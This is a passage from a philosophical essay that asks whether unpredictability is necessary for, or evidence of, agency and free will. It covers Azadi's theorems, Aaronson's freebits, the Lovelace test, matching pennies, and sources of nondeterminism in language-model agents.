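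| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 20° | 21° | 20° | 19° | 20° |
| Heating | on | off | off | on | on |

This thermostat keeps an internal state, acts partly on that state, and reads and changes the room's temperature. It therefore seems to meet all three conditions, but it is nowhere near Turing-complete. The cycle repeats every four minutes, so after a million minutes the room will be at 20° with the heating on. We can tell whether the system will ever reach a given state by checking four cases. Anyone who doubts that a thermostat could be autonomous can use the lever program instead, which also needs only a small memory.

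Azadi could reply that the conditions are stricter than they look, since the first version of the paper requires the agent and its environment to have everything needed to simulate a universal Turing machine, including a potentially unlimited memory in the environment. The first theorem is then true, but only because its conclusion is already part of the definition. The strict definition also doesn't match what people mean by autonomy. A robot with a fixed memory could become autonomous when someone gave it an endless roll of paper to write on, and lose its autonomy when they took the paper away.

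The first version also appeals to an intuition. Azadi argues that if outsiders could predict an agent completely, external inputs and a fixed algorithm would determine its behaviour, leaving no room for decisions that come from inside. But a predictor can take the agent's internal states into account. An engineer predicting what the thermostat will do at 20° has to know its stored state, because that state affects what it does.

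### What an agent could be set up to do

Azadi gets from Turing-completeness to undecidability by configuring the agent to imitate a Turing machine. The agent's update rule becomes the machine's table of rules, the agent's environment holds the tape, and the agent's goal is to reach a state that represents halting. But in Azadi's own model, the update rule and the goal are part of what defines an agent, so changing them produces a different agent. Azadi is more careful in the second version of the paper, using one fixed universal machine and varying only the input, but still has to turn the agent into that machine first.

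The proof therefore shows that some agents with these general features can run a universal machine, not that all of them do. Similarly, a programmer can make a laptop run a universal machine, but the laptop's payroll program only processes payroll.

Even if an agent could run a universal machine without any changes, we could infer little from this about its ordinary behaviour. A woman with a pencil and unlimited paper could work through the steps of any Turing machine by hand. No algorithm can determine, for every machine we might give her, whether she would ever finish, but her friends can still predict ordinary things she will do, such as stopping for lunch. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real systems don't have.

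### Program length and running time

Azadi's definition of computational irreducibility has a more basic problem. It counts a process P as irreducible if, for some constant c and almost all inputs i,

K(P(i) | i) ≥ T(i) − c

where T(i) is the number of steps P takes on input i. K(P(i) | i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output given the input, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the output when it receives the input.

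P is itself a program that produces the output from the input, so the left-hand side can't exceed the length of P by more than a constant, however long P runs. The inequality can therefore hold for almost all inputs only if P finishes within some fixed number of steps on almost all of them. The definition excludes every process whose running time keeps growing, including the ones Azadi wants it to describe. For example, a short program can print row n of Rule 30 for any n. It runs far longer for row 1,000,000 than for row 10, but its length is the same for both.

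The same confusion affects Azadi's claim that an irreducible system keeps generating new information. According to the paper, the complexity of even a deterministic system's history grows in proportion to time. But we can reproduce that history from the system's starting state, its rules and the number of steps, and a step count of 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write down. The history may still look full of new information to an observer with limited computing power, as the output of a pseudorandom generator does, but showing this requires a measure that accounts for computing time. Azadi mentions one such measure as a possible improvement, Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly the time a nearly shortest program needs to produce the output.

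### From undecidability to irreducibility

In the second version, Azadi states in Theorem 3 that if a question about a system's long-term behaviour is undecidable, the system must be irreducible for some starting states. The proof begins with the set of starting states for which the question is undecidable. That set is empty, because only a class of questions can be undecidable, not a single case.

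Azadi then supposes that a shortcut exists for finding the system's state at any time t. We could use it to check times 1, 2, 3 and so on until the property appears. But this doesn't contradict undecidability, because ordinary simulation also eventually finds the property if it ever appears. A contradiction would also require a procedure that recognises when the property will never appear. Azadi describes what would follow "if we could also construct" one, but doesn't construct it.

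The clock and display discussed earlier show that the theorem can't be repaired without further assumptions. Their process has an excellent shortcut, yet it is undecidable whether the display will ever show "yes". The shortcut makes each check faster, but there are still infinitely many times to check.

Azadi also argues more directly that a Turing-complete system must be irreducible because it can run Rule 110, which Azadi says Cook and Wolfram proved to be irreducible. Cook proved only that Rule 110 is universal.

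### Why Azadi excludes AI

The abstract of the first version includes implications for "designing autonomous AI". According to the second version, which cites the biologist Johannes Jaeger in support, no AI system, however complex, can have genuine agency or autonomy.

This is difficult to reconcile with the definition. None of the three conditions involves biology, and a program that keeps a memory and reads and writes files seems to meet them at least as clearly as a bacterium does. Computers are also the most familiar examples of Turing-completeness, if we ignore their limited storage. If computers aren't autonomous, meeting the conditions isn't enough for autonomy.

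Azadi adds three requirements in defining "enhanced" computational sourcehood, which builds on Krumm and Müller's idea that predicting a system might require reproducing its computation. The agent must adapt its processes to contexts that matter to its goals, produce actions that nobody could have listed in advance, and build structures that direct energy towards maintaining itself. Present software may well fail the last requirement, but then self-maintenance, not undecidability, would distinguish organisms from computers. A proof that autonomy requires unpredictability would have to start from these added requirements, but Azadi's starts from the original three.

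### Aaronson's Knightian freedom

Even if Azadi's theorems were correct, someone could still predict a program's behaviour by copying it and running the copy on a faster computer. Aaronson sets aside computational obstacles to prediction and asks whether physics might provide a stronger one.

Aaronson is interested in Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities. Suppose an urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. We can't predict the colour of the next ball, but we know the probability of red is one half. If we don't know the mixture or how someone chose it, we may have no good reason to use any particular probability. We could remove that uncertainty by opening the urn, but Aaronson's "Knightian freedom" requires uncertainty that no physically possible observer could remove or reduce to known probabilities.

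Aaronson regards Knightian unpredictability, in which even the probabilities can't be calculated, as necessary for free will. Ordinary quantum chance doesn't qualify. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability that it will decay within an hour. Aaronson doesn't think we would be any freer than the atom if a machine could calculate the probabilities of all our choices in the same way. He doesn't require every choice to be unpredictable, and accepts that people can often guess what others will do.

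A machine that predicted someone perfectly would need enough detail about the state of their brain. If the brain were like a digital computer, the machine could copy that state. But by the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If some of the person's choices depended on such states, a scanner might miss information needed to predict them.

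This isn't enough for Knightian freedom, because someone might know the probabilities without having a copy. Aaronson therefore considers the possibility of "freebits", quantum states whose uncertainty is Knightian because it goes back to the initial conditions of the universe. Freebits would matter only if the brain magnified their tiny effects enough to change a decision. Whether it does is partly a question for neuroscience, and Aaronson says he is sceptical of the overall picture.

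Ordinary software doesn't have Knightian freedom, because an operator can predict its behaviour by running an exact copy that includes the seed of any pseudorandom generator. A quantum random number generator would make the outputs unpredictable, but their probabilities would be known, so the software still wouldn't have Knightian freedom.

Software could still get Knightian uncertainty from an outside source. Aaronson discusses an objection in which someone connects a gerbil to a deterministic AI program, which uses the animal's unpredictable movements for randomness. The combined system would be as unpredictable as the gerbil, but it is hard to believe the gerbil would give the program free will. Aaronson doesn't claim that Knightian unpredictability is sufficient for free will, and he offers no other sufficient condition.

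The condition may also be unnecessary. Aaronson distinguishes strong compatibilists, who would still believe in free will if someone built a perfect predicting machine, from weak compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with deterministic laws but not with such a machine. His argument has little force against strong compatibilists. Suppose two people weigh the same reasons in the same way, but a scanner could copy only one of their brains. On Aaronson's view, only the person whose brain cannot be copied could have free will. He could answer that freebits help determine what she does, but it is unclear why an influence without known probabilities would make a decision more up to her than one with known probabilities.

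Nor does the argument show that *agents* must be unpredictable. A chess engine goes on pursuing checkmate after someone has copied it.

### Predictable people and reliable agents

List cites two papers as relating free will in machines to unpredictability. In *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence*, Krausová and Hazan (2013) ask whether a machine would need artificial free will to match or exceed the human mind, and they include "real random generator" among their keywords. In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) proposes a three-stage model that grew out of work on the autonomy of software agents. List replies that unpredictability is neither required for free will nor even helpful.

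In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács tries to use the paradox of predictability to refute a form of determinism that would make free will impossible. But the paradox rules out only predictions that the system receives, as we saw in the example of the box with two lights.

List's main counterexample is his own predictable habit of ordering non-alcoholic drinks. He also discusses Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett used the case to argue that a free choice doesn't require alternatives. List thinks Luther had an alternative but could not have taken it without abandoning his values. On either view, someone who knew Luther's values could have predicted his answer, and it would still have been his own.

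Reliable agents are predictable. A good accountant will refuse to falsify the books, and a friend who has promised to collect someone from the station will turn up. People often make themselves predictable on purpose, such as by signalling before they turn a corner. If autonomy required unpredictability, keeping a promise would make someone less autonomous than breaking it on a whim.

Someone who shares Aaronson's worry could reply that these predictions are harmless because they rely on the agent's reasons. List's friends expect him to refuse wine because they know he dislikes it. A machine that predicted his order without using his reasons would be more disturbing, because it might show that those reasons had nothing to do with his choice.

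The reply identifies a real difference between predictions, but a prediction can leave out someone's reasons even when their choice depends on them. Suppose a restaurant's computer predicts List's order from his old receipts, without taking his tastes into account. If he came to like wine, he would order it, and the prediction would be wrong. Now suppose a device in his brain makes him refuse wine whatever he wants. The predictions would be just as accurate, but List would no longer control whether he orders wine. The two cases differ in what produces the choice, and we can't determine that from the success of the predictions.

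A better machine might predict his order correctly even after his tastes changed. It would have to track his tastes or something that changes with them, such as the relevant states of his brain. The more situations a machine can handle, the more likely it is that its success depends on his reasons. An incompatibilist may still object that earlier causes fixed those reasons. But that is an objection to determinism, and it would apply even if nobody could predict anything.

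### A cat that decides by a random walk

Unpredictability could still contribute to agency without being necessary for it. In *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, Müller and Briegel (2018) give chance a central role in an agent's decisions. (Thomas Müller is a philosopher, not the physicist who worked with Krumm.) Müller and Briegel attribute *free agency* to cats and crows as well as people, and distinguish it from free will and moral responsibility.

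On one account, a free agent makes a causal difference, isn't limited to rigid responses, is flexible and adaptive, and acts in ways that make sense for it. A thermostat doesn't qualify on this account because its response is always a function of its input. A lottery machine isn't rigid, but it doesn't qualify either because it responds erratically.

Their model, called projective simulation, comes from machine learning research. When an agent perceives something, this activates one memory in a network. Activation then moves at random from one memory to another until it triggers an action. If the action brings a reward, the connections that led to it become stronger.

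Müller and Briegel illustrate this with a cat sitting beside a desk where its owner is typing. The cat first remembers how warm the sunny desk feels. It then either jumps up or remembers getting attention by interrupting its owner. From this second memory, it either jumps or remembers being pushed off the desk. From the third, it either walks away or returns to the thought of the warm desk. If the two possibilities at each point are equally likely, one round has these results:

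| What the cat remembers | What it does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Jumps | 1/2 |
| Warmth, attention | Jumps | 1/4 |
| Warmth, attention, being pushed off | Walks away | 1/8 |
| Warmth, attention, being pushed off | Starts again | 1/8 |

The cat jumps in three quarters of rounds and walks away in an eighth, so it is six times as likely to end up jumping as walking away. The overall probabilities are therefore 6/7 and 1/7.

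Learning can make the cat much more predictable. Suppose that after learning, the cat has a 1% chance of jumping after each of the first two memories and a 1% chance of starting again after the third. It will then walk away about 98% of the time. Müller and Briegel still count such an agent as free, because it acquired its firm habit by learning from more varied behaviour. They require that an agent be capable of non-rigid behaviour, but not that it be unpredictable on every occasion.

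They also use the model to answer Peter van Inwagen's replay argument, the source of the worry about Clara and the lamp. If we replayed the cat's decision many times, it would jump in about six sevenths of the replays, after remembering something pleasant. In the rest, it would walk away after remembering being pushed off the desk. Each action makes sense given the memory just before it, even though the outcomes look like a weighted coin toss from outside. The cat's own history also shaped the connections between its memories.

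This explains better than chance alone why the action belongs to the cat. It doesn't explain why the cat, after remembering getting attention, went on to remember being pushed off the desk instead of jumping. Müller and Briegel accept that nothing fully explains why one undetermined outcome occurred and not another, but they deny that attributing an action to an agent requires such an explanation.

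This answer depends mostly on the cat's memories and learning, and neither requires true chance. Suppose a programmer builds the cat with a pseudorandom generator. It could follow the same paths through the same memories and learn from the same rewards, but anyone with a full copy of the program, including the seed, could predict every jump if they also knew what the cat would perceive. Müller and Briegel would probably not call this cat free. They doubt that free agency is compatible with determinism, and they describe their own cat as non-rigid because the same perception and the same internal state can lead to different actions. That description doesn't fit the pseudorandom cat if its internal state includes the generator's. But they exclude thermostats for a weaker reason, that a thermostat's response depends only on its input, and this isn't true of the pseudorandom cat. They argue only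 that free agency can exist in an indeterministic world, and leave open whether a deterministic model could work too.

Unpredictability can have a practical use. A cockroach or a fly that always fled in the same direction would be easy to catch, and experiments have found that both escape erratically. This benefit depends on what the predator can predict, so a pseudorandom escape route would protect the insect equally well from any predator that couldn't work out the seed.

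## Whether surprise is evidence of an agent

Unpredictability could be evidence of agency even if it is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. A cough, for example, is evidence of a cold, although people also cough for other reasons and some colds cause no cough.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) describes the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Many later readers took her to mean that a machine can do *only* what people know how to order.

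In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and taken risks. This refutes the claim that machines never surprise anyone, but it also means that Turing's own haste caused most of the surprise. Someone who adds up a bill carelessly may be surprised by a calculator's total, but we learn nothing about the calculator from that surprise. Turing expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for such surprises. He thought this response led back to an argument about consciousness and away from surprise.

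In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that a machine that imitates a brain must seem to have free will. One way to create this appearance, he said, would be to make the machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Even this was unnecessary, because it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. He added that a random element would not solve the main problem of programming a machine to think. In 1950 he had written that he would not describe a computer with a random element as having free will.

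In the same talk, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something. The word "interesting" matters, because a random digit is unanticipated too. He compared the programmer to a gardener, who can grow a plant from a seed without understanding germination. The comparison shows that people can start a process without knowing what it will do, but a gardener's ignorance is no reason to think the plant decided anything.

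The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that Turing regarded free will as an "emotional concept", meaning that whether it applies depends on the observer's state of mind as well as on the object. On her reading, a machine has free will if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions, much as a tomato is red if it looks red to normal viewers. Proudfoot takes the normal observer to be the schoolmaster Turing wanted to train the machine, who would have no detailed knowledge of its workings. Surprise would then be more than evidence of free will, because by helping the machine appear free it would help to make it free.

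The comparison with colour has a weakness. A tomato still looks red to someone who has studied optics, but Turing wrote in 1948 that someone who has learned the rules of an object's behaviour may no longer consider it intelligent. A defender of this view would have to explain why the less informed observer's reaction is the one that counts. Turing also wrote that people are not tempted to see intelligence in something that seems to have little underlying plan, so by his account behaviour can be too random to seem intelligent as well as too predictable.

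### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's remark into a test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, lists its three conditions for an artificial agent and its designer:

1. The agent produces some output.
2. It does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
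3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output.

Bringsjord and his co-authors did not think every surprise showed that a machine had originated something. *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) quotes their imagined example of a robot in a car factory that mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a bumper. Some designers see the result as the first step towards a new kind of car. Bringsjord and his co-authors would not credit the robot with originating it, whether the cause was a hardware error or a programmer's bug. This seems right, since the robot wasn't trying to improve the car. But the test's conditions don't clearly exclude the bug, because a software bug can produce the same mistake every time, and the robot would pass if nobody with the designer's knowledge could trace it.

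The third condition also makes the result depend on who the designer is. Suppose a novice and an expert write the same program, and only the expert can explain one of its outputs. The novice's copy passes and the expert's fails, although both do the same things in the same way. Allowing for "someone with the designer's knowledge" helps if the novice hasn't tried to find an explanation, but not if the novice knows too little to find one.

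Riedl reports the opposite complaint, that no program can pass, because anyone with the resources to build the agent could also explain its output, given enough time. For a program that learns, they could work out what data it would have needed. Which complaint is right depends on what counts as an explanation. The designer of a deterministic program can always produce a record of every step, so no such program passes if that record is enough. If the explanation also has to be short enough to understand, an old and badly documented payroll program might pass.

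Riedl's own version drops the requirement that the designer be unable to explain the program's output. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator keeps adding requirements until the program fails, and the program's score is the average number of challenges it passes across many evaluators. A sceptical evaluator will pick requirements that the program seems unlikely to meet, so passing should be a surprise.

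In 2014 Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass his test, but current language models routinely write stories of this kind. He proposed the test as a measure of creativity and intelligence, so passing it doesn't establish agency. But it uses surprise better than the original test, because the evaluator is surprised that the program succeeded at something specific, which a program that produced random words would almost never do.

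### Why unpredictable machines seem to have minds

The psychologists Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that people attribute minds to things partly because they want to understand, predict and control them. They first surveyed students about their computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63, more frequent faults were also associated with the computer seeming to have beliefs and desires (a correlation of 0.34).

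Four experiments tested whether unpredictability, or wanting to predict, leads people to see a mind in something. In the first, people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that reacts when its owner presses snooze. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them, while others read only that it would do one or the other. Each person read predictable descriptions of half the gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of the rest. The table gives the average ratings of how much of a mind each machine seemed to have, where 1 means "not at all". The effect size d is a difference in standard deviations, and r is on the same scale as a correlation.

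| Experiment | People | Average ratings | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about gadgets | 32 | Unpredictable 2.02, predictable 1.69 (out of 7) | d = 1.03 |
| Rating gadgets in a brain scanner | 23 | Unpredictable 2.73, predictable 1.58 (out of 5) | d = 1.36 |
| Putting ten yes-or-no questions to a robot | 55 | Half yes 1.87, mostly yes 1.57, mostly no 1.26 (out of 5) | r = 0.34 |
| Watching videos of a robot | 63 | Paid to predict it 2.20, not asked to predict 1.65 (out of 7) | d = 0.56 |

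The effect in the first experiment is smaller than the reported effect size of 1.03 suggests. The ratings differed by a third of a point, or about 0.3 of the ratings' standard deviation. Most people gave even the unpredictable gadgets low ratings. The descriptions also varied in how much control the owner had, so unpredictability may not have been the only cause.

In the scanner, the unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that people also use to think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that participants were not just speaking metaphorically. They acknowledged that the same region helps process rewards and prediction errors, but they also found linked activity in other regions that people use to think about minds.

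In the third experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum typed questions to what they thought was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. A computer picked the answers at random, regardless of the questions, and only the proportion of yeses differed between groups. Visitors credited Asimo with the most mind when it gave five yeses and five noes, in effect answering by tossing a fair coin, although this rating was not significantly higher than the one for the version that mostly said yes.

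In the last of the four experiments, people watched videos of a robot, and some could earn a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next. Those offered money credited the robot with more of a mind than the others did. Both groups watched the same videos, so the difference must have come from the viewers.

People who see minds in unpredictable gadgets don't seem to be relying on a belief that agents are less predictable than other things, and the evidential claim depends on that belief. When Waytz and colleagues asked 39 more people, 62% said that predictable movement was more typical of a human. The group was about evenly split on whether predictability or unpredictability in a gadget would remind them more of a human.

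Thinking of a machine as having a mind may make it *feel* easier to predict. In a further study, 42 people watched videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. They felt they understood and could predict the things they had described in human terms better than those they had described objectively. The study did not measure whether their predictions were more accurate, and Dennett's intentional stance requires predictions that succeed.

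Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, found a similar effect in how people judge their own behaviour. People prompted to perform a random sequence of actions felt that they had acted more freely than people who performed a fixed sequence. In a second experiment, people also judged animated figures to be freer when the figures behaved randomly, even if most of the randomness came from their surroundings. This suggests that the viewers were responding to the pattern of behaviour rather than its source.

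More recent work on chatbots suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported a survey of 300 US residents, about two thirds of whom thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. More frequent users tended to attribute more conscious experience to it. The survey did not vary how predictable ChatGPT was, so it can't show whether surprising answers contributed to these attributions.

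All these studies help explain why people see minds in machines, but they do not justify doing so. They measure how likely people are to *call* something an agent when it is unpredictable. To justify inferring agency from unpredictability, we would need to know how often real agents are unpredictable compared with everything else.

### Matching pennies

The game of matching pennies illustrates when surprise should count as evidence of an agent. Two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One, the matcher, wins £1 from the other if the coins match and loses £1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p. An opponent who always shows tails will win an average of £(2p − 1) a round, and one who always shows heads will win £(1 − 2p). Unless p is one half, one of these opponents will make a profit on average. The matcher's safest plan is therefore to show heads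 or tails with equal probability. Game theorists call a plan that assigns probabilities to actions a mixed strategy.

A perfect player who follows this plan and a fair coin each produce any particular sequence of ten moves with probability 1/1,024. Ten rounds of such random play therefore favour neither explanation, however hard the moves were to predict. The perfect player has a goal and a reason for playing randomly, but an observer couldn't tell this from the moves alone.

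Now suppose the opponent favours heads. The matcher's best reply is always heads, and we see nine heads in ten rounds. A player who makes the best reply 95% of the time produces nine heads with probability 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.32. For a fair coin the probability is 10/1,024, or about 0.01. The result is about 32 times as likely from the player as from the coin. If we had started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the coin, they would now be about 3 to 1.

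But an agent has to be distinguished from more than a fair coin. A machine that shows heads 90% of the time, whatever its opponent does, would produce nine heads in ten with probability 0.39, slightly higher than the probability for the player. To tell the machine from an agent, the opponent can start favouring tails and give the matcher time to notice.

| Who is playing | Nine heads in ten when the opponent favours heads | Nine tails in ten when the opponent favours tails |
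|---|---|---|
| Player who makes the best reply 95% of the time | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Machine that shows heads 90% of the time | 0.39 | 0.000000009 |

If the matcher makes nine best replies in ten both times, the two results together are about 28 million times as likely from the player as from the biased machine. Nine tails would astonish someone who believed the matcher was that machine, but not someone who believed it was trying to win. A surprise is evidence of an agent when the behaviour is unlikely under the best explanation without a goal and more likely under an explanation with one. Formal measures of agency use the same comparison.

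Even a perfect player who randomises can reveal a goal if the stakes change. Suppose the matcher now wins £2 for matching heads, while everything else stays the same. The safest plan is to show heads only 40% of the time, because the opponent now has a reason to avoid heads. The matcher then wins an average of 20p a round whatever the opponent does. A fair coin would still land heads 50% of the time. Each of the matcher's moves would be almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, so it would take about 170 rounds, on average, to get evidence as strong as the nine best replies in ten.

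We also need to know how we heard about the surprising case. If a thousand people each test a machine that tosses a fair coin, about ten of them will see exactly nine best replies in ten. Someone who hears only from those ten, perhaps because the others had nothing worth reporting, can't use the ratio of 32. The same caution applies to stories about surprising software, since few people write about a program that did what they expected.

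### Rational players who cannot predict each other

In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent can learn how likely a perfect player is to make each move. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games even this is impossible. In their version, each player's winnings differ from the standard amounts by small sums that the other player doesn't know. The players meet repeatedly, see each other's moves and always choose the best move given their predictions.

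Roughly, the difficulty is that for almost any probability a player assigns to heads, one action is strictly best, and the player will take it. If both players predicted correctly, the one about to lose would know it and switch. They could avoid this by randomising, but a rational player is willing to randomise only if both actions are exactly equally good. This requires the opponent to show heads at a precise rate, which depends on winnings that the opponent doesn't know. Foster and Young showed that, whatever method perfectly rational players use to learn, they can't all come to predict one another even approximately.

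This theorem is the best theoretical reason to expect some agents to be unpredictable *because* they are rational. It resembles the prediction-defying box, since each player acts on a prediction and the other sees the action and may respond. But the theorem concerns players trying to predict each other from their moves alone, so it doesn't limit how well an outsider could predict them by running copies of both.

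The theorem also depends on the game. In matching pennies, each player gains by being hard to predict, but two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road gain by being easy to predict, because both want to avoid a crash. They usually keep to the side local custom requires, so an unexpected swerve would be a reason to suspect a burst tyre or a driver who had fallen asleep.

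## Language-model agents and other autonomous software

A language-model agent given the same task twice may produce two different plans, purchases or pieces of code. Such an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes text, the program carries out any action the text requests, such as a web search, and the program adds the result to what the model reads next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes the places where variation can enter this loop. Most of them make the agent unpredictable only to people who lack some information.

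### Sampling the next word

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary for how well that token would continue the text. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund request. For simplicity, each possible next step is a single token.

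| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0.869 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.087 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.043 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

At temperature 1, looking up the order has a weight of e^2.5, or about 12.18. The four weights add up to about 19.13, and 12.18/19.13 is 0.637. Halving the temperature doubles every exponent, so the weight becomes e^5, or about 148.4, out of a total of 170.8.

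The program then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the step whose share of that range contains the number. If it draws 0.7 at temperature 1, the agent escalates the case, because looking up the order covers the numbers up to 0.637. At temperature 0.5, looking up the order covers the numbers up to 0.869, so the same draw leads the agent to look up the order.

The number usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, so this unpredictability depends on what the observer knows. Anyone who has the model, the text, the settings and the generator's state can repeat the draw if their computer calculates the same scores.

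The random draw of the next token isn't a choice, but the scores that weight the draw might result from a comparison inside the model. If they do, lowering the temperature makes the agent more predictable without affecting that comparison, since the scores for a given text stay the same.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero the program normally skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. The same question can still produce different answers, although many users expect the answer to be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, reports a test in which a model was sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace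 as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

The differences come from rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears when it rounds the sum. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have almost the same score, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the lab's conclusion that nearly all such services vary mainly because their load, and therefore their batch size, changes. When the lab used arithmetic that didn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

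*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers to the same request could differ even when a server handled requests one at a time, depending on whether it reused stored calculations from an earlier request. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above zero, rounding had significant effects for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible effects for those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

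Thinking Machines Lab described a server's load as "effectively 'nondeterministic' from the user's perspective". An operator who had recorded every batch could in principle repeat the calculation. Operators can also remove the variation, but this slows the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic methods for debugging and verification. Many agents are therefore less predictable than they could be because making them predictable would slow them down, which has nothing to do with whether they make choices.

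The result also affects Porter's (2024) argument, in *Moral Agency in Silico*, that language models have free will. Porter set the temperature to zero to make the models deterministic, then tested whether they changed their moral judgements when a dilemma came to involve a personal relationship or social pressure. The 80 answers show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee determinism, but Porter's conclusion doesn't depend on determinism, because compatibilists hold only that free will *can* exist in a deterministic system. A more serious problem is that a model may change its judgement under social pressure because it is suggestible rather than because it has weighed a reason.

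### Opaque weights, long runs and a changing world

A model's scores depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. The developer has all these numbers but can't tell from reading them what the model will do. As with a chess engine, the behaviour may be hard to explain even though a copy can reproduce it.

Nobody has shown that a language model's calculations are irreducible, and speculative decoding, a common way to speed them up, suggests that they often have partial shortcuts. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps those that pass. This saves time only if the small model's predictions are often good, so much of what a large model writes must be predictable with far less computation than the large model uses.

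The opacity of the weights isn't evidence of choice. It only makes it harder to find out whether the model compares options.

Long runs magnify small differences. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that might ask a database for customers marked "active", or for those marked either "active" or "pending". The two requests differ by a few tokens but return different customers, and every later step builds on the result. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its usual course at each step, it will do so at least once in about 63% of runs of 100 steps. This divergence resembles chaos, except that someone with access can copy the agent's state exactly. Undecidability arises only for questions about agents that could run for ever with unlimited storage, and developers normally limit both running time and storage. A long run may give an agent more opportunities to choose, but two runs diverging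 doesn't show that the agent chose at any of them.

An agent may also behave differently between runs, even with a fixed seed, because a shop has raised its prices or a website fails to load. Suppose a shopping agent buys eggs from one shop on Monday and another on Tuesday because the first has become more expensive. Its owner may be surprised, but anyone following the prices could have predicted the change. The switch is evidence that the agent is looking for cheap eggs, whether or not it surprised anyone.

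### Martela and Keshet

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some language-model agents already have "functional" free will. His abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, discusses the examples of Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes how Voyager sets itself tasks, attempts them and builds up a library of skills, which it improves through experiment.

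Martela applies List's three conditions for free will and concludes that the only viable way to explain either system is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He doesn't claim that the systems are conscious or that they have what he calls physical free will, which would require their intentions to alter physical chains of causes. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that we need to assume such agents have free will to understand them and predict what they will do. On his view, attributing free will to an agent should make its behaviour less surprising.

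"Only viable" seems too strong for Voyager. It stores its skills as short, human-readable programs, so once it has picked a task, an observer can often explain its next actions from the code. The goal is more useful for explaining why it picked that task. The Spitenik isn't independent evidence, because Martela stipulates its behaviour.

Keshet comes to the opposite conclusion. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

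1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither of the features in step 2.
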